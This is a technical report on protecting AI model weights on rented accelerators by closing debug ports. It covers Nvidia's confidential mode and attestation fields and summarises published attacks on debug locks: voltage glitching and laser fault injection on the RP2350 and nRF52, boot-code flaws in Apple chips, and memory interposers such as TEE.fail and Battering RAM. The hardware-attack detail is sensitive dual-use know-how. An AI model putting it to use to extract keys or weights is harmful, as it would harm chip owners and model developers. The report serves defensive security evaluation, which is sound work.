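*Secure Software/Hardware Hybrid In-Field Testing for System-on-Chip* (Mulhem, Ewert and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to give a remote tester more detail without revealing the chip's contents. The tester sends a short starting number, which the chip expands into pseudo-random test patterns. A hash engine uses a secret key unique to that chip to condense the tested circuit's responses into a 256-bit signature. The tester looks up the signature in a fault dictionary, a list of the signatures that known faults would produce. For a simple check, the chip itself can compare the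 signature with a stored value.

This method hides the raw responses, but it can identify only faults already in the dictionary. An unexpected defect produces a signature that matches no entry, and because a hash scrambles its input, the analyst can't learn anything from a near match. The maker also needs a separate dictionary for every chip because each chip has its own key. The researchers demonstrated the method on a small RISC-V processor, where the hash engine needed about 7 percent as much logic as the processor design. It may be practical for a modest set of known faults on an accelerator, but they haven't tested it at that scale.

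Self-tests inside the chip miss faults on the board, but boundary scan can find them even if the maker has blocked debug access. An operator who combines boundary scan with replay and signed self-tests can locate most bad parts without opening the debug port.

The maker still needs raw scan data to explain a defect that its tests were not designed to find. ASSET InterTech and Southern Methodist University have proposed locking individual test instruments on the chip, so that an engineer could reach a self-test engine while the other instruments stayed hidden. Their lock opens when particular bits in the scan chain match a key, so it has the same weakness as a fixed password. A maker could keep the separate locks but open them with signed requests, so that an analyst could examine a faulty arithmetic unit without reaching the weights.

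## The case for closing the port during protected work and proving it is closed

A company that rents accelerators in someone else's data center can't blow their fuses and doesn't hold the keys that unlock their debug ports. It needs debug access to stay off while its weights and data are on the chip. It also needs evidence of this from the chip itself, not just a promise from the operator, who is best placed to attach a debug cable.

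Closing the port only during protected work protects the customer and still lets the operator diagnose faults. Once the customer has left, the operator can reset the accelerator, which erases its memory, and then use the port to look for faults. A permanently closed port rules that out, and a port with a signed unlock requires the customer to trust whoever holds the signing key.

JTAG access on Nvidia's Hopper GPUs and their successor, Blackwell, is "disabled when the GPU is operating in Confidential Mode", according to *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025). This mode shields a user's code and data from the machine's operator. *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (Nertney, 2023) had already made the same statement about the H100, a Hopper GPU.

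The promise matters because a debug bridge that reached HBM could read the weights even in confidential mode. Nvidia considers this memory safe from everyday physical attack tools and leaves it unencrypted. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Stephen et al., 2025), an independent analysis by IBM Research and Ohio State University, concludes that the GPU protects it with access controls alone.

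Nvidia aims to stop "basic physical attacks", such as a device that records traffic on the PCIe or DDR memory bus. It excludes "sophisticated" physical attacks and denial of service. Opening the package to probe the wires to HBM is out of scope, and Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, note that an attempt would probably ruin the chip. Nvidia doesn't say which group attaching a JTAG cable belongs to. Attaching one is simpler than tapping a bus, so a customer can reasonably expect protection from it. But Nvidia's JTAG statement appears in a passage about remote management through the BMC, so the company may have been thinking mainly of network intruders.

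### The three modes

| Mode | Encryption between CPU and GPU | Performance counters | JTAG port |
|---|---|---|---|
| CC-Off | Off | Available | Not stated |
| CC-On | On | Off | Disabled |
| CC-DevTools | On, by most accounts | Available | Not stated |

CC-DevTools is a mode that lets developers measure how fast their programs run. Nvidia's descriptions of it conflict. Nertney and Mandakolathur write that it keeps all the encryption on and makes only the performance counters accessible, but a post on Nvidia's developer blog says it runs "with security protections disabled". It is unclear whether "Confidential Mode" in the JTAG statement includes CC-DevTools, so a customer with valuable weights should insist on CC-On.

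The operator chooses the GPU's mode with a command sent over PCIe or through the BMC. The GPU can store the setting in a small permanent memory chip attached to it, and a change takes effect only at the next reset. According to Nertney, the reset blocks access to the GPU's memory until firmware has erased it. The firmware also clears the registers and sets up a firewall before the next user gets the GPU. A dishonest operator can therefore turn confidential mode off at any time, but the reset should erase the customer's data before the operator can read it.

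Public sources differ on which part of the GPU enforces the mode. Nvidia's patents name a security processor called SEC2, while an Nvidia conference talk names the Foundation Security Processor. Gu and colleagues couldn't settle the question because the firmware is closed-source. They see no security difference, since a customer has to trust both processors either way.

The researchers could test the firewall by reading the H100's entire 16 MB block of control registers, about 4.2 million fields, from the host. Roughly 333,000 fields (7.94 percent) returned a nonzero value with confidential mode off, but only 1,042 did with it on. The researchers asked Nvidia what those 1,042 fields do.

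This is good evidence that the mode changes what the hardware exposes, but the scan covered only registers that software can reach over PCIe. Nobody has published an equivalent test of the JTAG pins.

The port closes only as part of the whole protected mode, which requires a server processor that supports Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV, technologies that isolate a virtual machine from its host. The mode also slows traffic between the CPU and GPU to about 4 GB per second in Nvidia's early measurements, so filling an H100's 80 GB of memory takes at least 20 seconds. Computation inside the GPU still runs at full speed, so the slowdown matters little to a customer who loads a model once and uses it for days.

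### What Nvidia leaves open

Nvidia doesn't say whether the port is closed in CC-Off, the GPU's standard mode. A fuse or a signed unlock may protect it in that mode too, but a customer who rents a GPU without confidential computing has no public statement to rely on.

Nvidia also doesn't explain how the GPU disables the port. A fuse can't do it alone, because the mode is reversible. Fixed circuitry might cut the port off whenever the mode is on, or firmware might do it while the GPU starts. If firmware does it, the port could be open briefly after every reset. The customer's weights wouldn't be on the chip then, but an intruder might still reach firmware or the device's keys. A stolen identity key would undermine every later report from that GPU.

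Nvidia itself may still be able to reopen the port during protected work, because it signs all the firmware its GPUs run and could sign a version that leaves debug access on. A customer who checks the firmware would notice an unfamiliar version, but Nvidia also publishes the list of genuine versions and could add this one to it. Confidential mode therefore protects a customer from the operator much better than from Nvidia or a government that can compel it.

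### One report, from challenge to verdict

Customers check a GPU through attestation, in which the device signs a report about its identity, firmware and configuration. Nertney and the two analyses by Gu and colleagues together show how this check runs on an H100.

1. The customer's software, inside its protected virtual machine, generates a nonce, a random number for one use, of at least 128 bits.
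2. The driver passes the nonce to the GPU. The GPU returns a report with the nonce and 64 measurement records, each of which holds a hash of one component, such as a piece of firmware or a configuration. It signs the report with an attestation key.
3. The verifier, the software that judges the report, collects five certificates that link this key to Nvidia. Two come from the GPU and three from the driver. The verifier replaces the topmost certificate with its own copy, so that a tampered driver can't introduce a false authority.
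4. The verifier asks an Nvidia service whether Nvidia has revoked any of the certificates.
5. It checks the signature on the report and confirms that the nonce matches. An old report fails here.
6. It reads the driver and firmware versions from the report, downloads Nvidia's signed reference values for them, and compares the hashes. Any mismatch fails the GPU.
7. It issues a verdict. If the customer accepts it, the software marks the GPU as ready and programs can run.

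The customer can run the verifier locally or send the report to Nvidia's remote service, which stores each nonce for 24 hours and rejects repeats. Intel also offers a verification service, but it checks only the CPU's evidence and forwards the GPU's to Nvidia. With any of these options, Nvidia supplies either the verdict on the GPU or the values used to reach it.

The GPU's messages follow SPDM (Security Protocol and Data Model), an industry standard for how devices identify themselves. In the challenge step of DMTF's *SPDM Specification*, each side contributes a 32-byte random number, and the device signs the whole exchange. If an attacker alters a message in transit, the signature check fails.

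### How a report can describe debug access

Nvidia's *GPU Claims* lists "dbgstat", a field in the verification results that indicates whether the GPU's debug facilities are enabled or disabled. It appears in versions 2 and 3 of the claims. In version 1, the remote service reported it but the local verifier did not, so a customer with older local software may be missing it.

Nvidia doesn't define "debug facilities", which might mean JTAG, the developer-tools mode or both. It also doesn't explain how the verifier determines the field's value. The GPU might report its debug state directly, or the verifier might infer it from matching firmware hashes. In the second case, "disabled" would mean only that the GPU runs firmware that is supposed to keep debugging off.

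Nvidia issues its results in the Entity Attestation Token format, defined by the Internet standard RFC 9711. The standard has five values for debug status, and Nvidia's list uses only the first two.

| Value | Access now | Access since start-up | Who could reopen it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enabled | Open | Open at some point | Already open |
| Disabled | Closed | May have been open | Not specified |
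| Disabled since boot | Closed | Closed throughout | Not specified |
| Disabled permanently | Closed | Closed throughout | Only the manufacturer |
| Disabled fully and permanently | Closed | Closed throughout | Nobody |

"Disabled since boot" would suit a port that closes for protected work, because it covers the period since the last reset without implying that the port can never reopen. The last two values would answer the question Nvidia leaves open about its own access. Adding them would take Nvidia little work if its hardware already records the facts.

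SPDM itself can carry similar detail in a device-mode measurement, which has separate flags for non-invasive debugging, which only observes the chip, and invasive debugging, which can change its state. They show whether each kind is active now and whether it has been active since the last reset. Another flag shows whether anyone has used invasive debugging since the device left manufacturing, which would interest the buyer of a second-hand accelerator. Device makers can choose whether to support the measurement. Gu and colleagues describe the H100's 64 records as hashes of components and don't identify any that covers debug access.

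The debug setting can also be recorded in a certificate. DICE, a scheme from the Trusted Computing Group, gives each stage of a device's start-up its own key and certificate. The certificate can include a structure called DiceTcbInfo, which has a flag for debug mode. A verifier could then see from the certificate that a chip is unlocked and refuse it before reading any measurements.

Nvidia's newer verifier appears to use the DiceTcbInfo structure. *EAT Attestation Result (EAR) profile for Intel® Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)* (Kostal, Yeluri and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard by Microsoft, Intel and Nvidia staff, includes a claim for whether the DiceTcbInfo structures in the GPU's certificates match what the verifier expects. This comparison would catch an open debug port only if Nvidia's GPUs set the debug flag.

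The draft also has a claim for the debug mode of Intel's protected virtual machines, which run on the CPU. In that mode, the host can read a virtual machine's private memory. A customer has to check both this setting and the GPU port, since a closed port doesn't help if the operator can read the weights from the virtual machine that loads them.

Other chips on the board need the same check. On Hopper servers that pass eight GPUs to one virtual machine, data travels unencrypted between the GPUs through four NVSwitch chips. An open debug port on a switch might expose some of that traffic even if the ports on all eight GPUs were closed. Nvidia's *nvSwitch Claims* lists a debug-status field for the switches, so the customer can reject a server if a switch's debug port is open. Blackwell encrypts these links, which makes the switch less attractive to an attacker.

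Nvidia doesn't state whether open debug access makes its overall verdict negative. A careful customer would therefore write a rule that rejects any GPU or switch whose debug status is not "disabled", and apply it before releasing the key that decrypts the weights.

### Between one report and the next

A signed report describes the GPU at the moment of signing. Kostal and colleagues state that their combined result reflects only the state at the time the verifier collected the evidence, and that any later change requires a new check.

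Suppose a customer checks a GPU at 9:00 and again at 14:00, and an intruder opens the debug port from 11:00 to 12:00. A field that shows only the current state reads "disabled" both times. A flag that records any debugging since the last reset would reveal the intrusion at the second check.

In the hour between checks, an intruder could move 22.5 GB through a JTAG port running at 50 MHz, more than a quarter of an H100's memory. Hourly checks would catch someone trying to copy the whole memory, but not someone who wants only a key. The customer therefore needs the hardware to keep the port closed between checks. Nvidia's design would do that if a reset were the only way to reopen the port, and the GPU would then erase the weights before anyone could connect. Nvidia hasn't said that a reset is the only way, though its rule that mode changes require one suggests it is.

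The PCIe standard includes TDISP (TEE Device Interface Security Protocol), which holds a device in an agreed state and lets a protected virtual machine exchange data directly with it once the virtual machine trusts it. The interface starts unlocked. The host sends the device a request to lock its configuration, the virtual machine checks the device's report, and the interface starts running only after that check. If someone changes a locked setting afterwards, the interface goes into an error state and stops serving the virtual machine.

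Opening a debug port that can read the virtual machine's data would defeat the purpose of the lock, so a device should either refuse the request or enter the error state. This would be much better than repeated checks, because the device would react to the change itself. A buyer should ask which debug functions trigger the reaction, since each maker must connect its own debug circuits to the protocol.

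TDISP isn't available on Hopper GPUs. Nertney and Mandakolathur describe it as an option for Blackwell, provided the CPU, firmware and driver support it and any PCIe switch in between passes the encrypted traffic through. A common format for evidence from such devices is still being drafted, for example in the IETF's *EAT DA* (2026).

### Reports from a compromised chip

All of these checks rely on the GPU's own report of its state. An attacker who controls the firmware that reads the debug setting can make it report "disabled" while the port is open. Secure boot and the firmware hashes make this hard, because altered firmware should either fail to start or produce a different hash. But neither would catch changes that a debugger makes to the firmware after start-up, and debug access is what the customer wants to rule out.

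A chip can avoid this problem by tying its identity to its debug state, as Caliptra does. Public evidence is mixed on whether Nvidia's GPUs do the same. In 2025, Gu and colleagues wrote that the H100 measures certain security fuses and uses the results to derive its attestation key. If those fuses recorded debug access, an unlocked GPU would sign with a different key. The 2026 account describes the GPU mixing a fused secret with firmware measurements, and no longer mentions measuring security fuses.

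The customer's virtual machine can also be the weak point. It has authority to configure the GPU and often runs the verifier, so Gu and colleagues conclude that a break-in there also undermines the GPU's protection. Researchers have repeatedly found flaws in the AMD and Intel technologies that isolate these machines.

A genuine report may come from the wrong GPU. An operator could attach a GPU with an open port to the customer's machine and forward the challenge to one with a closed port elsewhere. Intel warns that checking the GPU alone isn't a complete confidential computing solution. Kostal and colleagues propose a combined check in which the verifier confirms that the CPU, virtual machine and GPUs belong together before the customer releases any secret. Their format also allows the answer "unknown", which a cautious customer should treat as a failure.

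The worst case is a stolen attestation key, and researchers have already extracted such keys from server processors with memory interposers. Someone who holds a GPU's key can sign a report listing any debug status, whatever the GPU's actual condition. The signature, nonce and hashes would all pass. Only the revocation check could stop the forgery, once Nvidia had learned of the theft.

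## Do the locks hold against someone who has the chip?

A blown fuse, a signed unlock and Nvidia's confidential mode all depend on circuits inside the accelerator to block debug requests. Someone who has the chip can attack those circuits directly. In an attack called fault injection, a brief dip in the supply voltage, or an electromagnetic or laser pulse, can make a running chip misread a bit or skip an instruction. An attacker can also take the chip apart and examine it under a microscope.

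People who favor permanent closure expect someone to find a flaw in any unlock procedure. People who favor a signed unlock or a protected mode expect a careful design to stop all but the best-equipped attackers. The best public evidence comes from microcontrollers, phones and PC processors, whose locks have failed at five points: the stored setting, the moment the chip reads it at power-on, the register that enforces it, the unlock code, and the design of the chip. The point of failure matters on an accelerator because some attacks require cutting the power, and the attacker then loses the weights in HBM.

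### The stored setting

Some microcontrollers keep their debug setting in flash, which is easier to alter than a fuse. Schink, Wagner and colleagues mention an attack that used ultraviolet light to reopen the debug port of STMicroelectronics' STM32F1 chips (*Unlock the Door to my Secrets, but don't Forget to Glitch*, 2024). The attacker has to open the package first and may damage the chip.

Fuses resist that treatment, but an attacker may be able to read them. Raspberry Pi, which makes the RP2350 microcontroller, ran a contest from August to December 2024 to extract a secret from the chip's one-time-programmable memory. One winner, the security company IOActive, examined the memory with a focused ion beam. Raspberry Pi's *Security through transparency* says that this "(almost)" demonstrated the extraction, because the method shows only whether at least one of two neighboring bits is set.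 The suggested defense is to set exactly one bit in every pair, so that all pairs look alike. *Extraction of Secrets from 40nm CMOS Gate Dielectric Breakdown Antifuses* (Zonenberg, Moor and colleagues, 2025) describes the attack in full. The RP2350's fuses are antifuses, the type that a voltage sets. IOActive expects the method to work on other antifuse memories but had not tested any when Raspberry Pi announced the results.

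Reading the fuses exposes an unhashed password or a decryption key, but it doesn't open a port that checks signatures. This kind of imaging normally destroys the chip, so a password is worth stealing this way only if the maker used it on other chips too. A key that decrypts a weights file stored elsewhere could also be worth destroying one accelerator to get.

### The read at power-on

Several attackers have interfered with a chip while it was reading its fuses. Aedan Cullen, another winner of the RP2350 contest, interrupted the power to the fuse memory during the read. The memory then kept returning the last value it had delivered, and the chip used that value as its security settings. The value happened to allow debugging, so the port opened regardless of what the fuses held, and Cullen could read out the secret.

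The RP2350 stores its debug-disable flag in eight copies and disables debug if at least three are set. That protects against a few bad bits, but not against a fault that makes the chip read the same wrong value for every copy.

Nordic Semiconductor's nRF52 chips, which are common in Bluetooth devices, have a similar weakness. In *Debug Resurrection on nRF52 Series* (2020), the independent researcher LimitedResults showed how to reactivate a debug port that the owner had locked. Nordic's *Informational Notice* (2020) confirmed that the technique works on every nRF52 chip and lets an attacker read and write all of its memory. Finding the right conditions may take hundreds or thousands of attempts, but the attacker can then repeat the attack, and the equipment can be relatively cheap. Nordic's only advice was to keep attackers away from the device or detect when someone opens its case.

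Nordic Semiconductor's *Informational Notice* (2021) announced a revised version of one nRF52 chip. The new version leaves the factory with its debug port locked. Opening the port requires both a stored setting and an action by the chip's firmware, so a single misread value should no longer be enough. Nordic says only that the change is meant to mitigate the attack, and it kept selling the older version.

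Some STM32 microcontrollers lower their protection level if the hardware detects an error while copying the security settings at start-up. According to Schink and colleagues, attackers who caused such an error reopened debug interfaces that the owner had switched off completely. Caliptra's life-cycle controller instead disables the chip when the fuse pattern is invalid. Accelerator buyers can ask the maker which approach its chip takes.

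Researchers broke the protection on another microcontroller without inducing a fault. Its debug interface worked for a short time after power-up even though the owner had turned the protection on, and they copied the whole flash memory within minutes. Nvidia's confidential mode could have the same gap if firmware rather than fixed circuitry closes the port.

### The register that enforces it

After start-up, a circuit has to store the decision to keep debugging off. In *Shoot on (Core)Sight*, Antoine Plin, an intern at the hardware-wallet maker Ledger, attacked this circuit on the A4 revision of the RP2350. By then, Raspberry Pi had released fixes in revisions A3 and A4 for the four fault attacks from the earlier research, according to *Security through Transparency* (Muench, Cullen and colleagues, 2025).

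Plin stored a 128-bit test secret in the RP2350's one-time-programmable memory and set up the chip as a cautious product maker would, with secure boot on, the glitch detectors at their highest sensitivity and debugging permanently disabled. However, the chip has an ordinary writable register that lets trusted software turn debugging back on. Ledger Donjon's *Photon-Emission-Guided Laser Fault Injection Enables RP2350 Secure Debug* (2026), a post by Ledger's security lab, quotes the datasheet's statement that this register can fully override the permanent setting. The fuses hold eight copies of the flag that disables debugging, but an attacker who can change the register doesn't have to alter any of them.

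Plin first located the register on the die using the faint infrared light that transistors give off when they switch. Plin uncovered the back of the chip, photographed it while test firmware switched different bits of the register, and subtracted one image from another. Each of the five comparisons took about 11 hours of camera exposure. Guided by the images, Plin scanned 82 square micrometers with a laser, about 0.006 percent of the chip's logic area, and found two spots, 1.7 micrometers apart, where a pulse switched on the two bits that open secure debugging on one processor core.

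Once Plin had calibrated the laser, restoring secure debug access took as little as 5 seconds. The access lasted until a cold reset, without further pulses. The register's software locks, which Raspberry Pi documents as protection against accidental writes, didn't stop the laser. The pulses also set these locks, so the chip's firmware could no longer turn debugging off.

Debug access alone did not give Plin the secret. As a negative control, Plin reopened debugging on a chip that had started normally and tried to read the secret. The read failed because the signed firmware had already blocked all access to that part of the memory, even by secure software. Plin then used a recovery function that still works on a locked chip and stops the chip before any firmware runs. In that state only the stored permissions applied, and they allowed secure software to read the secret. After a second round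 of pulses, Plin read all 128 bits.

Plin concludes that redundancy has to cover the register that grants debug access as well as the fuses. Firmware can't fully make up for a weak register. It could monitor the register for changes and reset the chip, but an attacker may halt the processor first, and the firmware doesn't run in recovery mode.

This is strong evidence about one chip, but Plin calibrated the laser and carried out the attack on the same RP2350, so the study doesn't show how much work a second chip would take. The equipment cost about $250,000, and exposing the back of the chip can ruin it. Pulses that cleared the register's bits also worked over a much wider area than pulses that set them, which helped the defender because a cleared bit means "closed" on the RP2350. The attack might be much easier on a chip where a cleared bit means "open."

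Other lasers cost far less. Tom's Hardware's *Hackers hope to democratize laser-based processor hacking* puts the best commercial equipment at up to $150,000, useful alternatives at about $10,000 and a planned open-source design at about $500. Kévin Courdesses, another contest winner, built a low-budget laser system and used it to get past the RP2350's signature check. Nobody has shown that such a system can change two chosen bits in one register, and doing so probably requires more precision.

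Plin's result weakens a main argument for permanent closure. The owner of this RP2350 had blown the fuse, but the laser attack still succeeded without an unlock procedure or signing key. Permanent closure still protects against a stolen key, but it withstands a laser only if the maker has also protected the circuits behind the fuse or left no way to override them.

Caliptra's signed unlock could be attacked at a comparable place, the register that holds the granted debug level. An attacker who could change that register would not need the signatures. The attacker might also avoid the early erasure of the root secrets by leaving the debug-intent pin inactive. A designer could guard against this by storing the level redundantly and opening the port only if the pin was also active when the chip started.

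### The unlock and start-up code

Many microcontrollers let anyone reopen the debug port, but erase the flash memory first to protect its contents. Schink and colleagues injected faults that stopped the erasure, so the chip opened the port with the data still in place. Sergei Skorobogatov first showed this in 2005 on an 8-bit chip. Schink and colleagues made it work on modern chips from several manufacturers and consider it a realistic threat to products. A failed attempt can destroy the data or the chip, so an attacker may lose a secret that is unique to that device.

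Schink and colleagues list failure analysis among the reasons manufacturers leave this kind of limited access available. An accelerator maker that did the same, wiping HBM and then opening the port for diagnosis, would have to protect the wipe as carefully as the lock. Clearing 80 GB takes far longer than clearing the few registers that hold Caliptra's root secrets, so an attacker has more time to interfere. The chip could check that the memory is empty before opening the port, so that an attacker would have to defeat both the wipe and the check. Tying keys to the life-cycle state, as OpenTitan does, would protect encrypted data even if the wipe failed.

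Courdesses used a laser pulse to make the RP2350 check a properly signed piece of data instead of Courdesses' own code, so the check passed and the chip ran that code. A debug unlock that checks a signature in software could fail in the same way.

Marius Muench, another winner, got the RP2350 to run unsigned code by making it skip one instruction while it handled a reboot command. Raspberry Pi had hardened the code that accepted the command, but the function that carried it out was written on the assumption that its inputs were safe. Muench took several months to find the weakness, but such weaknesses may not be rare. Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025) reports that, in simulations, a 20-line piece of code can contain about 20 places where one fault leads to the wrong outcome.

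Fault detectors help less than Raspberry Pi had hoped. Hextree, a security company hired by Raspberry Pi, found that the RP2350's glitch detectors caught many voltage glitches at their highest setting, but missed enough to make an attack practical. Electromagnetic pulses disturbed only a small part of the chip and did not trigger the detectors. Muench and colleagues add that Raspberry Pi had calibrated the detectors for the chip's normal clock, while the USB start-up code ran on a slower one. Hextree also defeated a protection that can only be bypassed with two well-timed faults. Raspberry Pi has since lowered its estimates of how well its detectors work, how hard it is to inject several faults, and how much a laser attack costs.

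Muench and colleagues tested all five attacks on a locked RP2350. Muench, Cullen and colleagues (2025) warn in *USENIX WOOT'25 Artifact Appendix* that two of the attacks require irreversible physical changes that may destroy the chip.

A flaw in start-up code can open a chip without fault injection. In June 2026, researchers at Paradigm Shift published usbliter8, an attack on Apple's A12 and A13 chips, which are in iPhones from the XS to the 11 and several other products. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the attack takes less than two seconds and needs physical possession of the device, a USB connection and a small RP2350 microcontroller board. A bug in the chips' USB controller lets the attacker overwrite memory the start-up code is using, because Apple left a memory guard in bypass mode. The attacker can then temporarily take the chip out of production mode or start unsigned software.

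Apple can't repair the start-up code in chips it has already sold. The demonstration did not break into the Secure Enclave, the separate processor that protects Apple's most sensitive keys, and the A14 and later chips appear to be safe. A tool on PyPI, a public software library, lists demotion "for JTAG" among its functions for older Apple chips with a similar flaw, checkm8. The Hacker News doesn't say whether demoting an A12 or A13 also opens JTAG.

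Usbliter8 should concern accelerator makers because their start-up code can't be changed after manufacture either. Caliptra 2.2 will let a chip load firmware over USB at start-up. Nothing suggests that Caliptra has Apple's flaw, but chip makers that use it need to restrict which memory the USB controller can access before the first packet arrives.

### Errors in the design

Intel disclosed a debug flaw in certain Pentium, Celeron and Atom processors in the same month that Nvidia disclosed one in its GPUs. According to Intel (2021), the flaw, CVE-2021-0146, allowed someone with physical access but no account on the machine to activate test or debug logic while the processor was running. Intel rated its severity 7.1 out of 10, compared with 4.1 for Nvidia's flaw.

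Mark Ermolov, one of the researchers who found the Intel flaw, says in Help Net Security's *Intel chip flaw could enable attacks on laptops, cars, medical devices* that an attacker could, for example, extract the encryption key from a lost or stolen laptop and read its disk. A later press release, Zawya's *Positive Technologies researcher discovers a new exploitation vector*, says the flaw allowed attackers to extract the chipset's key. Unlike Apple, Intel could reduce the danger on chips already in use, and it released firmware updates to do so. But an update only helps if the machine's manufacturer passes it on and the owner installs it.

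Design errors in debug locks are hard to find even when people look for them. In the 2018 HACK@DAC contest, 54 teams had 12 weeks to find security bugs in an open-source chip design. In *When a Patch is Not Enough*, Dessouky, Gens and colleagues (2018) ran a separate check with chipmakers' formal verification tools, which test a design against written rules. They planted most of the 31 bugs themselves, modeling them on real ones, and six of the 31 concerned the debug lock.

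| Bug in the debug lock | Origin | Formal tools | Contest teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Password-checking logic is wrong | Planted | Found | Missed |
| Only 31 of 32 password bits count | Planted | Found | Missed |
| Check doesn't reset after a correct password | Planted | Found | Found |
| Debug unit's reset doesn't work | Planted | Missed | Found |
| Password is fixed in the design | Planted | Missed | Found |
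| JTAG interface has no password | Already there | Missed | Found |

Neither the tools nor the teams found all six. Across the whole list, the tools found 15 bugs and the teams found 19, although Dessouky and colleagues knew what they were looking for when they ran the tools. A maker who relies on one kind of check could easily ship a flawed lock. These results come from a small open design. An accelerator maker has more money and more experienced staff, but also a far larger chip to check.

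This lock would have been weak even without the bug that makes its password check ignore one bit. At 50 MHz, an attacker could shift in every possible 32-bit password in about 46 minutes if the chip allowed unlimited guesses. The bug cuts this to 23 minutes. Using a 256-bit secret or a signature would have improved security more than fixing the bug.

### From a microcontroller to an accelerator

None of these attacks opened the debug port of a data-center accelerator. Two attacks targeted chips that resemble an accelerator more than a microcontroller does. A 2021 paper covers voltage glitching of Nvidia's Tegra X2, a chip for cars and other embedded systems that combines processor cores with a GPU. Sims reports in *The first unpatchable iPhone exploit in six years* that attackers more recently used a voltage-based attack to break into the start-up code of Microsoft's Xbox One. The console's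 main chip also contains a large GPU, so size alone doesn't rule out fault injection. Neither chip has HBM beside it or an accelerator's power supply.

If an accelerator had one of the same weaknesses, the attacker's gain would depend on whether the attack needs a restart.

| Where the lock fails | Effect on the weights in HBM | What the attacker could get |
|---|---|---|
| Stored fuse contents, read by imaging | Lost, with the chip | Keys and passwords in the fuses |
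| Read at power-on | Lost, until someone loads a model again | Firmware and keys in flash or fuses |
| Enforcing register | Kept, if the chip stays on | Whatever the debug bridge reaches |
| Unlock or start-up code | Usually lost in the restart, unless power stays on and the wipe fails | Firmware and keys, and perhaps weights |
| Design error | Depends on the error | Depends on the error |

A thief with a stolen accelerator therefore mostly wants keys. Someone who rents out a server is in a better position, because they can open the port with a fault during start-up and then wait for a customer to load a model. The firmware hashes would still match, so the customer would notice only if the GPU's report gave the port's actual state rather than the setting in the fuses.

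Some attacks are harder on AI accelerators because their transistors are smaller. An Nvidia H100 averages about 98 transistors per square micrometer. A laser spot one micrometer wide covers nearly 80 of them, so a pulse aimed at one bit would probably disturb its neighbors too. Plin changed exactly two bits on a chip with much larger transistors, which may not be possible on an H100 with the same equipment. But an attacker doesn't always need that precision, since a pulse that changes several bits still works if it opens the port.

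Finding the right spot also takes longer on a larger chip. Plin's camera covered about 0.18 square millimeters at a time. Photographing an entire H100 die this way would take about 4,500 positions and nearly six years for a single comparison. An attacker with leaked design documents might only need to search the root of trust, which occupies a small part of the die. Plin also worked from a public datasheet that describes the register, while accelerator makers publish almost nothing about theirs. These obstacles make the first attack harder but not later ones, because the layout is the same on every chip of that model.

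Voltage glitches should be harder to deliver to the main part of an accelerator. A module that draws 700 watts at around one volt takes about 700 amps, and the large capacitors close to the die that keep this supply steady also smooth out short glitches. The root of trust or the fuses might have a separate, much smaller supply, as the fuse memory does on the RP2350, and an attacker would target that supply.

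In packages like the H100's, the back of the die faces the heat sink, so an attacker who removes the cooling may reach the silicon without grinding through the package. The accelerator can't run at full power without its heat sink, but it needs much less cooling while starting up or idle. Taking a running accelerator apart would usually cut its power and erase the weights, so an attacker who wants them would have to prepare the module first, then put it back into service with some cooling and a clear path for the laser. That is much more difficult than the microcontroller attacks, and it would be easier to notice in a data center that someone else guards.

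Cost is unlikely to stop a determined attacker. A quarter of a million dollars is little compared with the cost of training a leading model, and chipmakers' failure analysts already use cameras and lasers on advanced chips. Attackers are probably limited more by skill and by access to spare accelerators, some of which they will destroy.

### How to test an accelerator's lock

Raspberry Pi learned more by paying people to attack its chip than from its own estimates, and an accelerator maker could do the same. The maker would give an independent laboratory several production modules from different batches, set up exactly as customers receive them, except with a random test key in the fuses and a known pattern in HBM in place of weights. It would also share the design documents, because the layout may not stay secret for as long as the chips last.

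One module should have its debug port left open as a control. If the laboratory can't read the test pattern through that port, the debug bridge doesn't reach HBM, and the lock matters less for protecting weights than for protecting keys. If it can, tests on the remaining modules will show how much protection the lock adds.

The laboratory would then attack the fuse read, the enforcing register and the unlock code, first with about $10,000 of equipment and then with the kind of laser setup that Plin used. It would test both a stolen module without power and a running one in a server that the attacker controls. The laboratory should report the number of attempts, the success rate, the number of modules destroyed, the time the second successful module took, and whether the accelerator's signed reports revealed the attack. Where a chip supports them, it should test the permanent fuse, the signed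 unlock and the protected mode separately. If all three fail at the same register, the choice among them doesn't affect protection against an attacker with a laser.

A maker can do part of this work before the chip exists. Researchers have simulated faults in the logic gates of a production-class GPU to study silent data corruption. The same kind of simulation could flip each bit between the fuses and the debug port to find which single faults open the port. Such a test would have revealed the weakness in Plin's register.

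A cheap attack that worked on several modules would show that the lock can't protect weights in a building the owner doesn't control. If the laboratory failed after months of work with full design documents, buyers would know roughly how much skill and money an attacker needs, though a better-funded team might still succeed.

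## Is the debug port the easiest way into accelerator memory?

A lock that survived such tests would still do little to protect the weights if an attacker had an easier way to reach them. A model's weights pass through the server's ordinary memory and across the PCIe link before reaching HBM, and on a shared GPU, other customers' programs run beside the model. Since 2025, researchers have broken server memory protections with equipment that costs less than $1,000 and tampered with GPU memory without any equipment.

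### Interposers on the server's memory

A memory interposer is a small circuit board that fits between a memory module and its slot, where it can observe or alter the traffic between the module and the processor. Confidential computing on Intel and AMD servers encrypts a customer's memory so that the operator can't read it, and researchers have used interposers in four recent attacks on it. In all four, the attacker needs brief physical access to the machine and control of its system software.

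WireTap, a passive attack from 2025, records encrypted traffic on older servers with DDR4 memory and builds a dictionary that matches encrypted values to the original ones, according to Intel (2025). The dictionary works because the encryption is deterministic, meaning that the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext until the key changes. An attacker who knows that a value must be one of a few possibilities can learn the ciphertext for each and recognize it later.

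In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) extended this method to DDR5, the memory in current servers. Earlier work had put the cost of such a setup at around $170,000, but they built theirs for under $1,000 from second-hand parts, using tweezers and a soldering iron. Their setup could monitor only one of the server's 16 or more memory channels, so they modified the operating system to send the data they wanted through that channel. They recovered an Intel attestation key from a fully updated machine by observing a single signing operation.

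Battering RAM, also from 2025, alters memory instead of just reading it. Its interposer costs less than 50 euros, according to KU Leuven (2025), where researchers developed it. The interposer behaves normally while the server starts, then redirects protected addresses to locations that the attacker controls, as its inventors explain in The Hacker News (2025). Keysight (2025) describes attacks on both Intel and AMD machines. On Intel, the researchers replayed a victim's encrypted data into a protected program of their own, which decrypted it. On AMD, they replayed the encrypted fingerprint of a legitimate virtual machine while starting a malicious one, so the malicious one passed attestation. Battering RAM works only on DDR4.

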